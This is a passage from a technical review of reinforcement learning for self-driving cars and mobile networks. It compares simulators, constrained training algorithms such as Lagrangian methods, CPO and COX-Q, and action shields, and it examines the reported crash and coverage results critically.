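Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tried to close this second gap in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* with a simulator called Gigapixel. It draws the scene from the driver's viewpoint in simple shapes, with boxes for cars, flat strips for lanes and small spheres for traffic lights. On one graphics processor, it simulates 50,000 steps a second, counting each car's steps separately. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, that is about 83 minutes of driving for every second of computing.

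Even at that speed, trial and error was too expensive for a large network that works from images, so the training has three stages:

1. A small "teacher" policy learns by self-play from exact object positions.
2. A larger "student" sees only the simple images and drives all the cars. From each situation the student reaches, the teacher drives on for a while in a copy of the simulation, and the student learns to plan the path that the teacher took.
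3. The developers retrain the part of the student that interprets images, using matched pairs of simulated and real pictures. The part that plans the route stays as it was.

The second stage resembles imitation learning, but the examples come from the student's own mistakes. The student therefore learns to recover from positions that would not appear in recordings of careful human drivers.

Rowe and colleagues tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic images, against the same network trained on human driving. The scores run up to 100:

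| Training of the DrivoR network | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving records | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Self-play did better on average without copying any human paths, but nearly all of the gain came from the medium scenes, and it did much worse on the extreme ones. A third version, trained on human records with extra simulated data, averaged 38.1, so self-play's lead over training on human records is small.

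### Training on rebuilt and generated roads

A simulator can also look realistic from the start. NVIDIA's AlpaSim rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and renders what the car's cameras would see if it drove differently. Its companion, AlpaGym, scores how the policy drives through a scene, and the training software uses the score to update the network. NVIDIA's worked example uses Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, which is too large to train on one graphics processor.

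The sample reward in NVIDIA's guide is

$$R = \text{progress} - 10\cdot\text{collision} - 5\cdot\text{off-road} - 0.01\cdot\text{distance from the recorded path}$$

If progress means the share of the route completed, a policy could gain ten percentage points of progress, cause one more collision in every 100 scenes, and earn the same reward overall. NVIDIA presents this reward as a deliberately simple starting point and says developers should add terms for the failures they observe. The guide gives no figures for how well the trained model drives.

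Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, do report results from AlpaSim. They used the same division of labour as Gigapixel, with a teacher that learns without images and a student that drives from camera views. In a separate experiment without images, this took about a thousandth of the simulated driving that direct reinforcement learning needed to reach the same performance. They then fine-tuned two existing camera-based models and tested them on 441 scenes that neither had trained on:

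| Model | Scene score | At-fault collisions | Distance per infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser before | 26.5% | 10.2% | 0.23 km |
| TransFuser after | 41.8% | 23.4% | 0.43 km |
| VaVAM before | 3.9% | 18.6% | 0.08 km |
| VaVAM after | 37.1% | 13.5% | 0.25 km |

Both scores rose, but TransFuser's rate of at-fault collisions more than doubled. Part of the increase may be because the model used to leave its route and now keeps driving, which gives it more chances to hit something. Anyone who judged the model by its score alone would have released a car that crashed more often. A separate limit on collisions, set at the old rate, would have prevented that release.

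In the last column, Alpamayo 1.5, the strongest model in the comparison, covered 0.92 km per infraction, compared with 3 million km for GIGAFLOW, which learned through self-play. The ratio means little because the scenes and the definitions of an incident differ. However, the gap is so large that exact knowledge of the surroundings and well-behaved traffic probably explain much of GIGAFLOW's result.

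Waymo says that rebuilt scenes break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded those views. This is a particular problem for trial-and-error learning, because a learner that explores will stray often, and the images are least reliable when it is learning how to recover.

Waymo's alternative is a world model, a neural network that generates the scene as the car drives through it. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's version produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the road layout, the traffic lights or the behaviour of other road users, and can add a snowstorm or an elephant by describing it in plain language. They can also rerun a real drive with different decisions to see, for example, whether the car could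 safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

Generated scenes can supply the rare events that are scarce in both human records and rebuilt scenes. In its announcement, Waymo does not say how closely the generated scenes match reality, and it describes their use in training only in general terms. There is hardly any real footage of a tornado or an elephant on the road to compare them with. A generated pedestrian could also look convincing but step off the kerb in a way that real people do not.

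### Errors that training exploits and goals that nobody wrote down

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward, and exploiting an error in the simulator can be the easiest way to do that. For example, if simulated drivers always brake when another car cuts in, the policy will learn that it can cut in without risking a collision. On a real road, some drivers will be looking at their phones and may not brake in time.

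The bias resembles the one in SPIBB's records. If training compares many policies and the simulator is wrong about each in a different way, the policy that scores best will tend to be one whose performance the simulator overestimates. More training can make this worse because the learner has more time to find such errors. Da Col and colleagues warn that training on large numbers of rendered images increases the risk of overfitting to the simulation, which is one reason they did most of the trial and error outside AlpaSim.

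Developers can limit the damage by varying the simulator, for instance by changing other drivers' reaction times between attempts, so that a trick that depends on one setting stops working. They can also keep the policy close to human driving. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for their entry in a public AlpaSim competition. Their planner first learned from recorded driving. During reinforcement learning, they froze its 48.3 million parameters, trained only 0.54 million added ones, and penalized the planner for moving away from the original policy's choices.

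An accurate simulator can also train the wrong behaviour if the developers leave something out of the score. Lim and colleagues' planner picks from 8,192 possible paths, rating each for collisions, staying on the road, progress and similarity to human driving. The labels it learned from omit ride comfort and the state of the traffic lights, and the team acknowledges that the car can drive through a red light.

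The similarity rating may lead the car to stop at many red lights, since the recorded drivers did. Lu and colleagues relied on imitation for traffic rules in the same way, and one of the 40 failures they sorted was a collision after running a red light. But copying is a weak safeguard when the progress rating pulls the other way. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward at each step was

$$\text{reward} = \text{route completion}\times\text{lane alignment} - \text{straying sideways} - \text{violation}$$

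Route completion and lane alignment each range from 0 to 1, and the violation term is 1 if something such as a collision ends the attempt. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything finishes its route sooner and incurs no penalty. NVIDIA's sample reward doesn't penalize this either.

More simulated driving would not teach the car a rule that is missing from the score. The omission is easy to correct once someone notices it. Traffic lights are an obvious case, but a less obvious rule, such as leaving room for an ambulance, could go unnoticed until the car is on the road.

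In a cellular network, the reward for antenna tilt measures coverage, capacity and quality, so training on it doesn't teach a policy to give special protection to a cell that serves a hospital. An operator who wants that protection has to add it to the reward or set it as a constraint, however accurate the simulated network is.

### From a simulated town to a real van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a policy trained only in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to drive a full-size electric van in Madison, Wisconsin.

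The team first had to account for differences in how the two vehicles steer. CARLA's default car has a wheelbase of 2.875 metres and turns its front wheels by up to 70°, while the Ford van has a wheelbase of 3.67 metres and a limit of 38.5°. In a simple geometric model, turning the wheels a quarter of the way to their limit would send the simulated car round a curve with a radius of about 9 metres and the van round one of about 22 metres. Huang and colleagues therefore retrained the policy to output a curvature and a speed, which a separate controller converts into steering, throttle and braking for each vehicle. Calibrating that controller and the camera for the van took about half an hour.

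The second difference was in the policy's input, which in CARLA was a perfect overhead map of the vehicle's surroundings. The van had to build this map from a single forward-facing camera, by labelling each part of the image and projecting it onto the ground. In a simulated check, the area labelled as road overlapped only moderately with the true road, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the score was below 0.01. The team trained the policy further on these poor maps to adapt it to them.

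Each step towards the real vehicle made the policy worse in simulation:

| Set-up in CARLA | Routes completed without a collision or violation |
|---|---|
| Perfect map, direct control | 57% |
| Perfect map, curvature and speed commands | 37% |
| Camera-based map, curvature and speed commands | 27% |
| Camera-based map with the original, unadapted policy | 20% |

In the third set-up, the policy ran a red light in 13 of 30 attempts and crashed in 9. Its score accounted for traffic lights, but they were barely visible on the map it used.

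Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the reward that the policy will earn in the real vehicle:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{real}] \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{simulated}] - C_1\epsilon_{\text{seg}} - C_2\epsilon_{\text{pid}} - \frac{C_3\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The three losses come from errors in labelling the image, errors in following the speed and steering commands, and the difference $\delta$ between the maps in training and those on the road. The formula helps show where performance is lost, but it is a weak guarantee. The discount factor was 0.98, so the last term is 2,500 times $C_3\delta$, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 50 times the largest reward for one step. If $C_3$ is about as large as that reward, a $\delta$ of 0.01 would make the last term about half of the maximum possible total.

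The road tests took place on 23 December 2025, with a safety driver on board and a speed limit of 15 km/h. The software also braked if the camera failed or the van left a permitted area. Huang and colleagues compared two policies that differed in their training reward. For both, a model that relates images to text rated how safe each simulated scene looked. The second policy's reward also used a larger model to describe hazards such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. Each policy had 20 attempts at each task:

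| Task | Successes with the simpler reward | Successes with hazard descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another vehicle | 14 | 18 |
| Get around a stationary obstacle | 5 | 16 |
| Stop at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 2 | 15 |

For a policy with no real-world training, doing this at all is a real achievement. However, 15 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 51% and 91%. The safety driver had to step in at the stop sign four times in 20 with the better policy and 16 times with the other.

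The simulator predicted these results poorly. With the camera-based map, the two policies succeeded in 8 and 6 of 30 simulated attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. On the van, their results differed widely at the obstacle and the stop sign. The policy trained with hazard descriptions did much better on the road than in simulation, probably because the road tasks were short and simple, while the simulated routes had dense traffic and signals. The other policy clearly improved only at following a vehicle, and its success rate at the stop sign was half its rate in simulation.

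The better policy may also have responded only weakly to danger. When the team played it recorded images of a pedestrian at the stop sign, it lowered its desired speed from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h. The recording did not change when the desired speed dropped, so this test cannot show what the policy would have done next. Even so, the 15 km/h limit in the road tests kept the van far below the policy's desired speed for those images.

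The policy had trained in one simulated town, and its success rate fell to between 0 and 10% in four other CARLA towns, with or without the changes made for the van. Better cameras and calibration would not fix this, because the policy needs more varied roads in training. On roads unlike those in training, the van would still depend on its speed limit and safety driver.

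## Training algorithms that keep to a constraint

Mistakes made while training in a simulator cause no real harm, but the finished policy must still stay within the limit, $d$, set by the operator or regulator. Some algorithms aim for that limit directly by solving a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Many of these convert the limit into a penalty and adjust the penalty's weight during training.

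### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method combines the reward and the limit into one objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

$J_R$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ the expected cost. The Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Training alternates between two updates:

1. With the policy fixed, the algorithm measures the cost and changes the price: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\right)$.
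2. With the price fixed, it improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using $r-\lambda c$ as the reward at each step.

The Lagrange multiplier, which weights the penalty for cost, rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. It cannot go below zero because a negative multiplier would reward the policy for causing harm. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

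Suppose a network drops 5% of its calls and the operator allows 2%, so $J_C = 0.05$ and $d = 0.02$. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, and its step size $\eta$ is 10. Assume that the best policy for a given $\lambda$ drops a fraction $0.05 - 0.1\lambda$ of calls, and that each round of training moves the current policy's drop rate halfway to that value. The right multiplier is then 0.3, at which the best policy drops exactly 2% of calls.

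| Round | Calls dropped | New price | Best policy at that price | Calls dropped after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 + 10 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.3 | 2% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.3 + 10 × (0.035 − 0.02) = 0.45 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.45 + 10 × (0.02 − 0.02) = 0.45 | 0.5% | 1.25% |

In round 3 the network is exactly at the limit, but the penalty weight on dropped calls is 50% higher than it should be, so the policy keeps getting more cautious. The weight then falls too far, to about 0.26. By round 8 the network drops 2.2% of calls and is over the limit again.

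The Lagrange multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it peaks just as the dropped-call rate returns to its limit. The resulting swings die out in this example. Doubling $\eta$ makes them larger, and dropped calls fall to 0.6% before climbing to 2.5%. PID-Lagrangian methods, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, damp the swings by basing the multiplier on the current violation and its trend as well as the total.

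Outer-loop link adaptation already does something similar in mobile networks. On average, it changes its correction in proportion to the gap between the error rate and the target. It works well there because a busy phone reports success or failure for many packets a second.

Crashes provide far less information. Suppose the limit is one crash in 10,000 trips, the policy crashes once in 5,000, and the algorithm updates the penalty on crashes after every 1,000 trips. About 82% of those batches contain no crash, so the penalty falls after each of them, even though the policy crashes twice as often as the limit allows. The occasional batch with a crash raises the penalty sharply. On average the penalty rises, as it should, but the trend takes many batches to show. According to *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), constrained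 methods often fail to eliminate violations mainly because there is less to learn from as violations get rarer.

### When the price never settles

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right policy. In one of the earlier tilt examples, no weight made the middle policy score higher than both the cautious and the aggressive one. A Lagrangian method would keep adjusting the weight around the value where those two score the same, and training would keep switching between them. The average over all rounds could meet the limit, but the final policy would depend on when training stopped.

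Theorists deal with this by mixing the policies from many rounds. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, do so in an algorithm that estimates how the system behaves, runs the two updates on that estimate, and collects new data with the resulting mixture. For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ decisions per episode, they prove how many episodes the algorithm needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are

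$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ if the cost may exceed the limit by } \varepsilon,\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if it may not exceed it at all}$$

where $\zeta$ is how far below the limit the safest policy can stay.

The first number is the same as for learning without any constraint, and the second is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$. With 100 decisions per episode, each with a cost of at most 1, and a safest policy that stays 5 below the limit, strict compliance takes about 400 times as many episodes. If the safest policy can stay only 1 below the limit, the factor is 10,000. The results apply to problems small enough to list every state and action, so they indicate roughly how the difficulty grows but don't predict how many episodes a car would need.

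In the strict case, "zero violation" describes the policy at the end of training. For the training period, Liu and colleagues add up each episode's cost minus the limit and count only a positive total as a violation, so an episode at twice the limit followed by one with no cost counts as no violation. This measure suits a budget for resent packets but not a limit on crashes.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

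Another way to reduce overshoot is to keep each change to the policy small. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, is the origin of this approach for constrained problems. It builds on an earlier method that limited the size of policy updates without a cost constraint. At each update, CPO solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[A_R(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]\le d,\quad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

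$A_R$ is the advantage of an action, meaning how much more reward it should bring than the current policy $\pi_k$ gets on average in the same state. $A_C$ is the same for cost. The averages are over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. The last condition limits how much the two policies' action probabilities may differ on average.

The first condition predicts the new policy's cost from data that the old policy collected. The prediction is good only if the two policies end up in similar situations, which is why the step has to be small. CPO comes with a bound on how wrong it can be:

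$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\delta$ = 0.01, the fraction is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If a crash costs 1 and $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.001, the bound still allows an expected cost 1.4 above the limit, equivalent to more than one extra crash per episode. The real excess will usually be far smaller, but the bound does not guarantee this.

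The bound also assumes exact advantages and an exact solution to the problem, but in practice CPO estimates the advantages from samples and approximates the objective and constraints with simpler functions. The problem is certain to have a solution only if the current policy already meets the limit. If no solution exists, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost, and the policy may stay over the limit for several updates.

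In driving simulations, policies trained with CPO have been far from safe. In the Waymo tests by Keswani and Bhattacharyya, CPO's average cost was 2.00, compared with 0.16 for a replay of the human drivers. On *nuPlan*, CPO's average was 3.26 and the replay's was 0.07. Adding a little noise to the simulated lidar raised CPO's Waymo cost above 10.

Their results also show how an average cost can mislead. On the Waymo scenarios, the algorithm with a PID-controlled multiplier had the lowest cost, 1.15, but it left the road in 36% of scenarios, compared with 16% for CPO. It reached its destination in 67% of scenarios, compared with 88% for CPO.

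The study mainly examined an addition to these algorithms, a network that predicts how many steps remain until the next violation and passes the prediction to the policy. Adding this network reduced the cost for four of the five algorithms on the Waymo scenarios. On *nuPlan*, it reduced the cost for three and roughly doubled it for the other two.

### Widening a set of safe settings

The Lagrange multiplier rises only after the policy has violated the constraint, so the method is a poor choice for learning on a live network. There, an algorithm can instead start from settings it has good reason to think are safe and widen that set a little at a time.

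Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, use this approach for networks in which much of the base stations' processing runs as software on shared servers. The operator chooses, for example, how much processor time each component gets. A setting $u$ counts as safe if the network meets its requirements with at least probability $\delta$. The method, Causal Online Learning (COL), works in two phases:

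1. It watches the network without changing anything. Engineers supply a graph of which quantities affect which others, and COL uses it to work out from the recordings what some changes would do.
2. It tries new settings, one at a time. For each setting it keeps a predicted probability of success, $m(u)$, and a margin for uncertainty, $\kappa(u)$. It tries only settings for which $m(u)-\kappa(u)\ge\delta$, and among these it prefers the ones that promise the most information for their cost.

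As an invented example, suppose $\delta$ is 80%. The prediction for half a processor core is 90% with a margin of 20 points, so the cautious estimate is 70% and COL doesn't try that setting yet. It tries 0.6 cores first, and the network performs adequately. Because similar settings tend to have similar effects, this result shrinks the margin at half a core to 8 points. The cautious estimate is now 82%, so COL adds half a core to the set.

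In a small simulation, the algorithms adjusted the processor and memory shares of servers that had to respond within 50 milliseconds. COL made about 6 unsafe changes before it converged. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used version of the Lagrangian method, each made more than 60,000. When the load and the effects of these settings changed over time, COL made about 20 unsafe changes, CPO about 23,000 and PPO-Lagrangian about 64,000.

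The simulation suited COL, though. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian search for one good policy, not a map of safe settings, and they started without the causal graph. The simulated response time was also a smooth curve with its minimum near the middle, so giving the servers more than half of the available processor share made them slower. Real servers rarely behave like that. COL was also less safe than the comparison suggests. Each change used at least 0.5 of its budget of 20, so it could make at most 40 changes, and at least 15% of those it made were unsafe.

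Hammar and colleagues also ran COL on a test network of four software base stations with simulated radio links, after 168 hours of passive monitoring. In one experiment, COL chose when a busy cell should hand phones over to its neighbour. The monitoring had covered the whole range of settings, so COL needed almost no unsafe changes. In the other, it chose processor allocations between 0.3 and 3 cores. The monitoring had covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores, and COL made several unsafe changes to learn about the rest of the range. The paper's claim of "up to 10×" better efficiency comes from the handover experiment and compares COL with a version of itself that skips the first phase. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were too slow to test, because 60,000 changes at 15 seconds each would take 250 hours.

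COL produces a map of settings. Hammar and colleagues suggest restricting a learned controller to that map as a next step, so they have no data on how often a finished controller would violate the requirements. The map also has a modest guarantee on the test network, where, with 70% confidence, every setting on it meets the requirements at least 80% of the time. The guarantee holds only if the network's behaviour stays the same, which it rarely does for long.

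### Keeping coverage above 60%

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Low Risk Antenna Configurations for Mobile Communication Systems*, took a similarly cautious approach with simpler mathematics. They simulated three base stations in an area 500 metres square, with a controller that chose each antenna's tilt and compass direction. The reward was the share of phones with both a strong enough signal and low enough interference, and the limit was meant to keep this share above 60%.

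The controller starts from a policy that experts consider safe. For each configuration it keeps an average of the costs observed so far and adds a margin:

$$\bar{c}=\hat{c}+\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that configuration and $\beta$ is a constant that the designer sets. After 25 tries, the margin is a fifth of what it was after one. The controller then solves for the mix of configurations with the highest estimated reward whose padded cost stays within the limit.

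| | Safe method | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in training with coverage below 60% | 0 of 400 | 31 of 400 |
| Coverage at the end of training | 77% | 79% |

The constrained algorithm avoided all 31 drops, but its final coverage was two percentage points lower. If each episode lasted an hour on a real network, ordinary Q-learning would have left more than 40% of phones without proper service for 31 hours. Zhang and Wang don't test the finished policy separately, but the constrained algorithm caused no drops in the last episodes of training.

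The constraint itself does not guarantee that record. It limits the expected value of

$$c=\exp\left(\frac{1-\text{coverage}}{\epsilon}\right)$$

to $e$, about 2.72. If $\epsilon$ is 0.4, the cost reaches the limit at exactly 60% coverage. But a controller that gave 80% coverage seven times in ten and 40% the rest of the time would have an average cost of about 2.5, and so would comply. Untried configurations are another weak point. The formulas give them an estimated cost of zero, so only the margin keeps the controller away from them, and a designer who chose too small a $\beta$ would get a reckless controller with a constraint attached. Even if the true rate of drops were constant, none in 400 would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.7%.

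### Crashes in training and crashes afterwards

In driving, two recent studies count crashes during training separately from crashes by the finished policy. Both took place entirely in simulation.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an off-policy algorithm. Off-policy learning reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy, so it needs less driving, but it tends to underestimate cost, for the same reason that Q-learning from records overestimates reward. COX-Q counters this by discarding the lowest predictions of cost.

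COX-Q also restricts exploration. When the expected cost is already over the limit, it explores only in directions that should raise the reward without raising the cost. Otherwise, it explores to increase the reward, but shortens any step that would take the expected cost over the limit. For example, if the expected cost is 6, the limit is 10 and a full step would add 8, it takes half the step.

The car had to overtake on a two-lane highway, turn left at a junction without traffic lights, and get through a T-junction. Leaving the road, hitting something or driving into oncoming lanes cost 10. Each algorithm trained for 512,000 steps per task and then drove 2,000 test trips. The table adds up the three tasks:

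| Algorithm | Crashes and road departures in training | Crashes and road departures in 6,000 test trips | Test trips that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID, which discards old experience | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC, with COX-Q's cost estimates | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

The comparison between COX-Q and ORAC is the most informative because they differed mainly in how they explored. Restricting exploration cut training crashes by 57% but made little difference to crashes by the finished policy, although ORAC's car drove so hesitantly that it often failed to finish. CAL had the fewest crashes in training but far more than COX-Q afterwards, so a low count in one period does not imply a low count in the other. Each algorithm trained only once per task, so small differences such as 152 against 138 could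 be chance.

No algorithm met the limit of 0.01, which allows one failure in 1,000 trips if discounting is ignored. COX-Q had 23 crashes or road departures per 1,000 trips overall and 7 on its best task. Li and colleagues deliberately set the limit near zero to keep the car over it throughout training and push the cost as low as possible. Under the basic Lagrangian method, a limit that the policy never reaches would amount to a penalty whose weight grows without end.

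The second study includes something close to a direct test of a penalty against a constraint. Hu and colleagues trained a standard off-policy algorithm, SAC, which appears to have subtracted the cost from the reward, and SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrangian constraint. They compared both with their own method, GTR2L. It learns to predict how traffic will react, estimates the risk of each action from the predictions and their uncertainty, and limits that risk with a multiplier. The figures below are averages over five training runs of 1,000 trips each, or 2,000 for the long route:

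| Task and traffic | Training collisions: SAC | SAC-Lag | GTR2L | Final collision rate: SAC | SAC-Lag | GTR2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, lighter | 167 | 83 | 73 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Left turn, heavier | 110 | 132 | 53 | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Straight across, lighter | 22 | 22 | 19 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Straight across, heavier | 26 | 33 | 23 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Two sets of lights, lighter | 270 | 166 | 94 | 21% | 18% | 5% |
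| Two sets of lights, heavier | 297 | 265 | 111 | 28% | 23% | 9% |
| Long mixed route | 556 | 454 | 284 | 25% | 18% | 6% |

Adding the constraint to SAC cut training collisions by about 20% in total, though in two set-ups there were more. The finished policy collided less often on the harder tasks, but the results varied widely between runs. On the long route, the standard deviation was 13 percentage points for both versions, nearly twice the difference between them. The constraint didn't make the car slower to succeed, either. The average success rate was 87% for SAC, 90% for SAC-Lag and 96% for GTR2L. (The paper also gives a score that combines success and speed, but some of the printed scores are higher than its formula allows.)

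The penalty in this comparison was weak. On the tasks with traffic lights, a car travelling at 10 metres per second earned 2 points per step and lost 1 for a collision, so SAC-Lag may have done better only because its multiplier could raise the penalty. A designer who raised the penalty by hand might have got the same improvement. GTR2L's larger gain over SAC-Lag can't come from having a multiplier, since both have one. More likely explanations are GTR2L's prediction model and Hu and colleagues' decision to let it alter risky actions during the tests.

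### Does the training need constraints?

The strongest simulated drivers are evidence that a constraint does not make the finished driver safer. GIGAFLOW and CaRL learned from ordinary rewards and matched or nearly matched the best rule-based planner of their time on *nuPlan*, while the constrained policies above crashed on at least a few per cent of short trips. However, the two groups trained in different simulators and at very different scales. CaRL trained on about a thousand times as many samples as COX-Q did for each task, so the gap may be due more to scale than to constraints. Still, none of these studies has shown that a constraint produces a safer finished driver than a well-chosen penalty with the same amount of training.

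There is a theoretical reason to expect a similar result. If the Lagrange multiplier settles, it becomes a fixed penalty weight that a designer could have used from the start, had they known its value. Designers can also put more of the rules into the reward, as Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) do in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*. Their reward depends on safe following distances and on the stage of the manoeuvre. They point out that constraints on expected cost, like penalties, can permit violations, especially early in training and in unfamiliar conditions.

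Ramirez and colleagues defend constraints on the grounds that the right penalty weight is hard to find by hand and changes whenever someone edits the reward. Li and colleagues add that some driving data will have to come from real traffic, because simulators are not accurate enough, and that a learner has to behave safely while collecting it.

The reply is convincing for learning on a live system. The 31 coverage failures in the antenna study would have affected real customers, and the slightly better policy at the end would not have made up for them. The constraint has to hold from the first action, so the operator can't use a basic Lagrangian method that starts with a Lagrange multiplier of zero and an untrained policy. The operator needs a method that starts from a known safe policy and tries new settings cautiously. Even that would not make it acceptable for a car to learn in traffic,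 since COX-Q restricted its exploration and still crashed or left the road more than 4,500 times.

The reply is somewhat convincing where simulators are scarce or slow. On a test network that needs 15 seconds to settle after each change, a method that tries fewer bad settings saves days. In a fast driving simulator, a crash only requires a restart, so there is little reason to use a more complicated algorithm just to reduce the number of crashes.

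When the limit comes from outside, such as a licence condition on dropped calls, the developer needs a finished policy that meets it. A Lagrangian method is convenient because the developer can enter the limit directly. A developer with a good simulator can also train several policies with different penalty weights, measure each one's cost on unseen scenarios, and discard those over the limit. A policy from a constrained algorithm needs the same measurement, since its training may have stopped during an upswing in cost or, as with COX-Q, may never have brought the cost down to the limit.

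## Checking and overriding actions while the controller runs

A policy that stays within its safety limit on average can still propose a dangerous action in a particular situation. A shield is a component that checks each action before it reaches the car or network and replaces any that look unsafe. Developers can add a shield to a trained policy or use one during training, when it may let the policy learn on a live system.

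### From proposal to record

A shield goes through four steps at every decision:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as tilting an antenna down by one degree.
2. The shield checks the proposal, either by predicting what would happen next or by comparing it with what a trusted controller would do.
3. If the proposal passes, the system carries it out. Otherwise the shield substitutes another action.
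4. The software records the situation, the proposal, the action taken and the result.

The check has to finish before the action is due, which leaves hours for antenna tilt but less than a millisecond for link adaptation.

Which action the software records affects what the policy learns. Suppose the policy proposes tilting up, the shield keeps the antenna where it is, and the reward is good. If the software credits that reward to tilting up, the policy will learn that tilting up is harmless. Ericsson's tilt shield avoids this by passing the learner the action it actually performed. But the learner then gets no evidence about the blocked action and may keep proposing it.

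Engineers also need a record of which actions were blocked. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou, Mujumdar et al., 2021) describes a screen that shows network operations engineers the chosen actions in blue and the blocked ones in red. If the share of blocked actions rises, either the policy or the shield no longer suits the network.

### Ericsson's tilt shield: predict, then pick the best

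Aumayr and colleagues built two versions of their shield. One uses a small neural network to predict a cell's risk scores for coverage, capacity and quality after a tilt change, based on the current scores and the proposed change. The shield compares the predictions for the learner's proposal and the baseline's, and carries out the proposal with the better predicted result.

In an invented example, the learner selects a downward tilt and the rules select no change. The network predicts a coverage risk of 0.5 and a quality risk of 0.2 after tilting down, and 0.3 for both if nothing changes. The sum of the squared risks is 0.29 for tilting down and 0.18 for no change. Lower is better, so the antenna stays where it is.

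The team trained the predictor on simulated data covering many tilt angles and network conditions. A second predictor, trained on records from a real network, worked about as well in the simulation. An operator could therefore build such a predictor from records it already has.

The predictor is less accurate in conditions unlike its training data. Its listed inputs don't include the antenna's current angle. A one-degree change moves the beam much further near the horizon than at steeper angles, so the same change can affect two cells with the same risk scores very differently.

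Aumayr and colleagues ran each experiment six times with different random seeds. Without a shield, the learner at first performed much worse than the rules. With the predictor, it stayed close to them from the start and soon did slightly better on average reward and coverage. The results appear as curves, so the gain is hard to measure precisely. The shield slowed learning slightly.

The team's second baseline, trained on past tilt changes, did worse than the rules. When the shield had both baselines to choose from, it could still pick the better proposal. This would help an operator whose rules work well in one district and badly in another.

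The discount factor in these experiments was zero, so the learner counted only the reward immediately after each tilt change. Suppose the reward is −0.30 at 4°, −0.35 at 5° and −0.20 at 6°. An antenna at 4° has to pass through the worse setting at 5° to reach the better one at 6°. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to 6° and staying there is worth −2.15, against −3.0 for staying at 4°. With a discount factor of zero, the learner compares only −0.35 with −0.30 and never moves. The predictor also predicts one step ahead, so it would block the move even if the learner proposed it.

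### Ericsson's gradual handover

The other version, the k-shield, chooses at random between the baseline's action and the learner's at each decision, without making predictions. It picks the baseline's action with probability k. At first k is close to 1, so the baseline makes nearly all the decisions. Every few episodes, the shield compares the average reward with that of the previous episodes and lowers k by a fixed amount if the reward has not dropped.

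In the experiments, the shield made this comparison every two episodes and lowered k by 0.1 each time the reward stayed high enough, so the learner could take full control after about 20 episodes. In the simulation, the combined controller followed the baseline while the learner was weak, then switched to the learner as it became better than the baseline.

The handover rule has weaknesses that may not show up in a predictable simulation. While k is high, the reward mostly reflects the baseline's decisions, so it is a poor measure of the learner's performance. If the reward only fluctuates at random, about half the comparisons will lower k, and a learner that has not improved would take over after about 40 episodes. The formula also never raises k, so the baseline does not return if the learner later gets worse. An operator would want the rule to compare the learner with the baseline directly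 and to return control to the baseline when results decline.

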